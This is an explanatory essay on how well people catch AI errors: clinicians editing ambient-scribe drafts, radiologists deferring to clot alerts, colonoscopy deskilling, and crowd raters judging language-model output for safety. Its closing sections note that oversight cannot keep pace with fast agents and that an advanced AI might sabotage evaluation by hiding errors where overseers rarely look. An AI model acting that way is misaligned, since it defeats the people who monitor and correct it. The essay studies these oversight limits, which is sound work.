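Few clinicians sign AI-drafted notes without editing them. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 84.5% of clinicians edited scribe drafts moderately, 13.5% rewrote them heavily and 1.9% accepted them with almost no changes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 visits and found that clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%).

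Clinicians also correct drafts that sound too sure. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' edits added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Without such wording, a later reader can't tell that a diagnosis in the note was only a suspicion.

Clinicians often ignore AI drafts of patient messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts, although use later rose to 35.8% in one of them. In that pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Clinicians who discard a draft are unlikely to pass on its errors, so the simulation by Biro and colleagues may overstate how many errors would reach patients. But clinicians also rejected drafts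 for their tone or irrelevance, so better-written drafts could increase use and leave clinicians with more errors to catch.

Clinicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. In the emergency department trial, they edited 48 of the 58 drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested an AI that interviewed actors playing patients and wrote notes for a supervising physician to approve. The physicians often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of the diagnoses or plans.

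Editing can also remove correct information. In a study of six emergency physicians in South Korea and 50 cases, evaluators scored notes from 1 to 5. Average completeness was 4.34 for raw AI drafts, 4.23 for drafts the physicians had edited and 4.03 for notes they wrote without AI, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. The edited notes also scored higher for correctness than the physicians' own (4.38 against 4.20). A doctor who misses some of the AI's errors may therefore still produce a better document than they would alone. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, similarly writes that rushed physicians routinely leave things out of discharge summaries.

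How a clinician revises a draft also matters. Nine ophthalmologists used AI drafts to answer questions about cataract surgery, 144 in all. For some answers they edited the draft by hand, and for others they told the model to revise it. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) found that instructing the model took less effort but introduced errors. Each revision produces new text, which the doctor would have to check again.

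Clinicians could catch fewer errors in a scribe's note if they review it long after the visit, because their memory is often the only thing they can compare it with. One clinician quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* said the AI captured many details that they might have forgotten to include. A clinician who has forgotten a detail can't notice that the AI got it wrong or left it out. Delay shouldn't make contradictions within the note harder to spot, since finding them doesn't depend on remembering the visit. No study described here has measured the effect of delay. A hospital could measure it by randomly assigning clinicians to review notes straight after each visit or at the end of the day, then comparing both sets of reviewed notes with recordings of the visits.

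### How checking uses up the time saved

Suppose a doctor needs 12 minutes to write the woman's discharge letter, but only four to read and tidy an AI draft. The draft contains 40 statements, and checking each against the record takes 15 seconds on average.

time saved = 12 − 4 − (statements checked × 0.25) minutes

| Statements checked | Time spent checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 8 minutes |
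| 12 (drugs, doses, diagnoses and follow-up) | 3 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 32 | 8 minutes | 0 minutes |
| All 40 | 10 minutes | −2 minutes |

Even checking all 40 statements wouldn't reveal that the letter omits warfarin. If the doctor spends another three minutes searching the record for missing facts, using the draft takes five minutes longer than writing the letter from scratch. A doctor who knows the patient well could confirm many of the statements from memory, which would save time but make the check depend on that memory.

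In practice, drafts save less time than in this example, which leaves less time for checking. *AI Discharge Summaries Cut Physician Cognitive Fatigue* (Yesil, 2026) reports that drafts save barely three minutes per discharge summary, although they also reduce burnout. Twelve extra checks of 15 seconds each would use up those three minutes. For patient messages, TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds, which is enough for one check.

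An exhaustive review takes far longer. In research by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, Clinical Trials Arena reports. Labelling for research is more laborious than a clinical check, but a hospital that adopts AI drafts to save time can't expect its doctors to review them nearly that thoroughly.

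### Remedies that direct the check

Doctors can't check everything, so developers try to make each check faster or flag the statements that need checking. Linking each sentence to its source would make checks faster. In the example above, if links cut the time per statement from 15 seconds to five, checking all 40 would take a little over three minutes.

We lack evidence that links to the source help reviewers catch more errors. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes a system that shows the source data alongside each summary. The paper says this makes errors easier to identify, but it doesn't report a test with reviewers. Links should help most with unsupported additions, which would have no source to link to. A wrongly expanded abbreviation would still link to the right abbreviation in the source, so the doctor would have to open the link and think about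 what the letters meant. Links wouldn't help with missing facts, which have no sentence in the draft to link from. A page full of links might also reassure doctors who never open them, much as a persuasive explanation can.

*CARE* (2026) describes software that flags sentences in a summary that may be invented, and sentences in the source that the summary may have wrongly left out. In a small test, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, reviewed summaries with and without the flags. They found 79.0% of the important omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, even though they had the source and had been told to look for missing facts.

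The higher figure counts omissions that either the clinician or the software highlighted. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3%, an improvement of about ten percentage points that could be due to chance. The study didn't record whether they accepted each flag, so some flagged omissions may have stayed out of the final summary. Even with the flags, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 56% of the invented sentences.

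Hospitals could also have a second AI check the draft before the clinician sees it. The audit by Fox and colleagues suggests that such checks can be precise. A physician on the team confirmed 20 of 21 errors that the AI panel had verified, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 they examined. A precise checker would give clinicians few false warnings, but these figures don't measure how many errors the panel missed.

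In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages. One automated checker flagged 43 messages, and an enhanced version flagged 36. Even if every automated flag was correct, the first checker missed at least 14 of the messages physicians had marked, and the enhanced version missed at least 21. The checkers flagged fewer clinical reasoning problems than the physicians did, but about twice as many communication and readability problems.

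Automated checkers have particular trouble detecting omissions, a problem that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls "omission blindness". The paper reproduces instructions that tell a language model to examine each item in a note that is worded differently from the transcript and ask whether it would mislead a clinician. A model following these instructions starts from the note's contents, so they do little to direct it to missing facts. A checker would be better suited to finding omissions if it listed the important facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

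A template can make some omissions visible without a second AI. In Bokhari and colleagues' study, psychiatrists used a template that put "not done" beside any part of the assessment they hadn't covered, and one psychiatrist realized from this that they had skipped the patient's forensic history. If a scribe failed to record something the psychiatrist had asked about, the note would wrongly read "not done", and the psychiatrist might notice the error. The template can flag only the topics on its list. The study collected opinions from eight psychiatrists and didn't count the omissions they caught.

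Some errors are predictable enough for clinicians to look for them directly. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* recommends a targeted review for the typical faults of scribes, including words attributed to the wrong speaker and statements that remain after someone has corrected them. A clinician who changed their mind about a treatment during the visit would know to check what the note says about it. The emergency department trial suggests adding expanded abbreviations to the list. A targeted review takes much less time than checking every statement, but it won't find errors that nobody has anticipated.

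Requiring clinicians to edit every draft before signing is the least promising remedy. Most already do, and a clinician could meet the requirement by shortening a sentence. A hospital could instead leave the doses in a discharge letter blank for the doctor to enter from the record. If the doctor forgot one, the blank would be easier to notice than a wrong dose in a finished draft. This would be a form of cognitive forcing, and it would use up some of the time the draft saves. The doctor could also copy a dose incorrectly, so the hospital would need to compare the errors in these letters with those in letters drafted with the doses filled in.

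## Whether the findings hold in daily practice and for other AI systems

Most of the available catch rates come from experiments in which clinicians spend a few hours on cases that researchers chose. A hospital that tested its own discharge letters would learn how its doctors check drafts during ordinary work. The table shows how the experimental conditions probably affect the results.

| How experiments differ from practice | Measured catch rate is probably | Reason |
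|---|---|---|
| The AI is often wrong | Too high | Participants who meet many errors have more reason to distrust the AI |
| Disease is common | Too high for missed disease, too low for false alarms | People who expect to find disease search longer and report fainter signs |
| No patient is at risk | Slightly too low | Clinicians may take more care with a real patient, and can order another test |
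| Use is brief | Too high or too low | Over months, clinicians may learn the AI's weaknesses or stop looking for its errors |

The frequency of errors may matter less than it seems to, because readers in the mammography and heart-sound experiments mostly did not notice that the AI had become less reliable. The catch rate also depends on which errors a study uses, rising when planted errors are absurd and falling when the set consists of the faintest cancers.

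It is also unclear whether having no patient at risk affected the results. Radiologists did no better when they could earn a bonus, and junior clinicians did no better when the stakes for a simulated patient were higher. But neither situation is the same as being responsible for a real patient.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which vision researchers call the prevalence effect. Someone who has searched hundreds of images and found nothing tends to stop sooner on the next one and to want stronger evidence before reporting anything.

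Wanting stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a faint shadow is four times as likely to appear on the mammogram of a woman with cancer as on that of a healthy woman:

odds of cancer after seeing the shadow = odds before × 4

If half of the women in an experiment have cancer, a woman with this shadow has an 80% chance of having it. In a screening programme where one woman in 200 has cancer, her chance is about 2%. Among the women the AI did not flag in the earlier screening example, about one in 1,900 has cancer, and the shadow raises that chance to only 0.2%. A radiologist who recalls women with at least a 1% chance of cancer would recall a woman with this shadow in the first two groups but not in the third.

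When an AI is more accurate, its remaining misses are harder to catch because they are rarer among the cases it doesn't flag. Experiments include many cancers because researchers would otherwise need 200,000 mammograms to collect 100 misses, at the rate in the earlier example.

The prevalence effect lowers detection with or without AI. In practice, radiologists therefore probably catch fewer of the cancers that AI misses than they do in experiments, but the experiments could overstate or understate how much the AI's presence changes that number.

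### Five years of reading scans with AI

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an AI tool in ordinary use at a large academic health system. The tool detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted. The study covers 117,063 scans, 62,915 of them taken after the tool was introduced, and the reports of 389 radiologists.

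Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. The team concludes that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but a similar gap would appear even if they never saw the AI's answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot, and the AI and a radiologist each find 95% of the clots and correctly clear 98% of the other patients. If their errors are unrelated, the AI flags 113 patients and the radiologist agrees on 91 of them, or 80%. The radiologist also agrees on 865 of the 887 patients the AI clears, or 97%. The radiologist disagrees with the AI on 22 patients in each group, but those 22 are a larger share of the positive results because there are fewer of them.

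Radiologists rejected 30% of AI-detected clots in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or become less critical of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged them to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and liability.

Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are correct. The table shows how learning and deference could produce the same fall in rejections.

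| | Correct flags rejected | False flags rejected | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned which flags to trust | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Second year, if they deferred more to every flag | 7 | 5 | 12 |

If radiologists have learned to judge the AI's alerts better, they still catch all 12 false alarms and no longer reject any real clots. If they have started deferring to the AI, they catch 42% of false alarms instead of 100%, and more patients without a clot receive blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding.

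To tell these apart, researchers need a reference standard that doesn't depend on the AI or the original radiologist. Specialists could reread a random sample of scans from each year without seeing the AI's result or the first report, and use other tests and the patient's later history to settle doubtful cases. The sample would have to include accepted flags, rejected flags and scans that the AI had cleared. Rereading the cleared scans would show how often radiologists caught the AI's misses. The present data can't show this. In 1.6% of scans, radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, but some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, and nobody counted the clots that both missed.

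The closest substitute in the study is a second scan within 30 days, which 1,375 patients had. Only 26 of them had a first flag that the radiologist had rejected. Both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on the second scan in 65% of these cases, and both found one in 31%. The second scan can't establish whether there was a clot at the first, because a clot can dissolve or a new one can form in between.

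In the records, the AI flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans, so accepting an extra 18% of its flags should have added about 19 diagnoses per 1,000 scans. But the share of scans with a diagnosed clot did not discernibly change from around 10%. The patients or the flags may therefore have changed, as well as how often radiologists accepted the flags.

Individual radiologists also differed greatly. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. The most sceptical 5% had rejection rates above about 65% at first, 30% by the second year and 50% by the fifth. These extremes are unreliable because some radiologists saw few flags, but a hospital's average could still hide radiologists who accept every flag.

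### Whether outcomes reveal a wrong AI

Clinicians can learn which AI answers to trust only if they find out what happened to their patients. A biopsy usually reveals when an AI has wrongly flagged cancer, but unnecessary treatment is easy to miss if the patient stays well.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong if they saw the outcome immediately. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. For each patient, physicians saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

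| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with and without the drug | 70% and 20% | 70% and 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

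In both experiments, physicians treated the "high sensitivity" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. They also believed that a useless drug worked.

Physicians who followed the label saw less of the evidence that could have shown them it was wrong. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. That left only six or seven untreated patients from whom the physician could learn that people recovered just as often without the drug. The physicians' ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, as they would have been if the physicians had considered only the share of treated patients who recovered.

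Relying on the label was sensible at first, because the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the physicians' ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. The experiments had no group with labels from another source, so they don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than other labels. The participants also reported their own profession on a recruitment website. In daily practice, doctors can draw on test results, colleagues and medical knowledge.

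Feedback is usually slower and less complete in practice than in these experiments. Institutions can fill some of the gaps through monitoring, but they need some patients for whom clinicians didn't follow the AI, or another independent way to find out who was ill.

### Whether long use weakens the skill to check

The main evidence that relying on AI erodes clinicians' own skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for detecting adenomas. The AI was active on some days and off on others.

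The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they started using the AI. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

A change in the patients might explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Sánchez adds that detection may vary with the season. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but other differences could have affected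 it.

Colonoscopies with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. Doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly replaced, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, a habit that would be easier to reverse.

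In a reply also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals let doctors' ability to work without AI decline. They recommend practicing regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

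Later evidence is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
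|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly from before AI to after it, once the team adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, so a smaller loss than the one in Poland remains possible.

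The *Endoscopy* editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors at one centre for three years. The doctors' unaided detection didn't decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas improved. The research team included developers of the AI.

None of these studies measured how often doctors caught the AI's errors. But an AI-second workflow depends on what clinicians can find alone, so hospitals have reason to keep testing their unaided performance. Trials would also overstate the AI's benefit if the comparison group had become worse at working without AI, and they would count some errors the AI had caused as ordinary human errors.

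### The assumptions behind a human in the loop

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for judging human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This depends on several conditions, none of which is met just by naming someone as the overseer. Overseers must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible in the time available.

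A general claim that a person will catch an AI's errors relies on five assumptions. Clinical studies give reasons to test each one.

| Assumption | Clinical evidence | How to test it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer looks | Radiologists searched less of the breast with AI, and doctors opened an optional tool less often later in their shifts | Record what overseers open and examine |
| The overseer can tell | Junior clinicians detected 15.8% of false statements in AI-written medical text | Give overseers known errors without the AI's verdict |
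| The overseer judges independently | Readers found 71% of AI-missed cancers without the AI and 39% with it | Compare the same cases with and without the AI's answer |
| The overseer has time and authority | Checking a whole draft can take longer than writing it | Measure the time available and whether overseers can stop the system |
| The overseer learns of mistakes | Physicians believed an AI's labels after seeing 60 outcomes | Check that outcomes reach the people making decisions |

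The first four assumptions combine to give the catch rate:

catch rate = share of errors examined × share of those recognised × share of those on which the overseer keeps their judgement × share of those they can correct in time

If these shares are 80%, 70%, 70% and 90%, the overseer catches only 35% of the errors, even though none of the shares looks alarming on its own. Whether the overseer learns of mistakes affects whether the shares improve over time.

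Organisations can undermine oversight even when the overseer is capable. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. They also warn that poor designs can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Alert overload can similarly leave clinicians with the authority to act on each warning but no time to assess it.

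### Checking language models

Developers of language models rely on people to judge AI output, both in training and in safety testing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied one such task at Google DeepMind. An AI and paid online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority verdict of several workers on 80.6%.

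The workers were more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences it was least confident about (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the workers could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence.

On low-confidence sentences that the AI judged wrongly, workers were right 61.5% of the time without help and 64.0% of the time when they saw only the evidence, a difference that could be due to chance. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse than without help. This resembles the clinical finding that people give up correct judgements when an AI contradicts them, and suggests that an AI can help an overseer more by finding evidence than by giving an answer.

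In a later round, the workers had become more accurate, and the evidence no longer helped them. The full output, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them perform worse than they did without help. An organisation that tests its oversight only once may therefore keep a design that has stopped working.

Asking people to review only the answers the AI is unsure of also leaves its confident errors unchecked. The 280 sentences that workers reviewed included only about 111 of the 236 the AI got wrong. No one reviewed the other 125 or so, more than half of its errors. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cutoff partly because it gave the best result on this set of sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

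Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested AI assistance on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. They collected answers from 416 online workers and took the most common answer from three workers on each question. On the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, these groups were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when Gemini divided each question into smaller ones.

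This loss did not show in overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without AI help, 61.7% with Sonnet's answers and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, while it rose on safe plans. As in breast screening, people with AI help became less likely to notice a danger that the AI might miss.

Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't establish that the assistance caused the loss. They also identified the AI's errors from answers it gave separately, which could differ from the advice the workers saw. But the workers' unaided judgements were worth keeping, because their unaided errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. It was hard to tell when to prefer the workers' judgements, since the methods for choosing between human and AI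 answers did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

### Tasks that people cannot check

The clinical evidence is most relevant to systems whose output a trained person can judge without help. The readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment could usually do so, so they had an independent judgement to protect. If no available expert can follow an AI's scientific argument, asking an expert to judge first doesn't help, because the expert has no independent judgement to protect. The overseer then needs another way to test the answer, such as an experiment or smaller steps that a person can verify.

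Doctors can also often learn the correct diagnosis later, from a biopsy or the course of the disease, but someone who oversees an AI that gives strategic advice may never learn what would have happened under a different plan. Without a reliable answer to compare with, an organisation can't calculate a catch rate or recognise a double fault.

Some AI systems also act too fast for anyone to review each step. If a group of AI agents takes 1,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check one, the person can check 120, or 12%. Even a perfect reviewer who checks actions at random would catch only 12% of the errors, and some harm could occur before the review. Gaube and colleagues note that people may be unable to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time. People could still approve the few actions that are hard to reverse, limit what the agents can do, and check samples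 afterwards, but other safeguards would have to catch most errors.

Jain and colleagues warn that more advanced AI might deliberately sabotage the process of judging its output. Such a system could put its errors where overseers are least likely to look, which medical image software doesn't do. A catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes would then greatly overstate the share of the system's errors that overseers would catch.

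Training can produce a similar problem without any intent to deceive. If people approve wrong answers that look right, and developers train a model on those approvals, the model learns to produce more such answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which concerns AI that could match or exceed people across many tasks, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. A radiologist who defers to a wrong flag harms one patient, but a rater's mistake can enter the training data and affect the model's answers to all its users.
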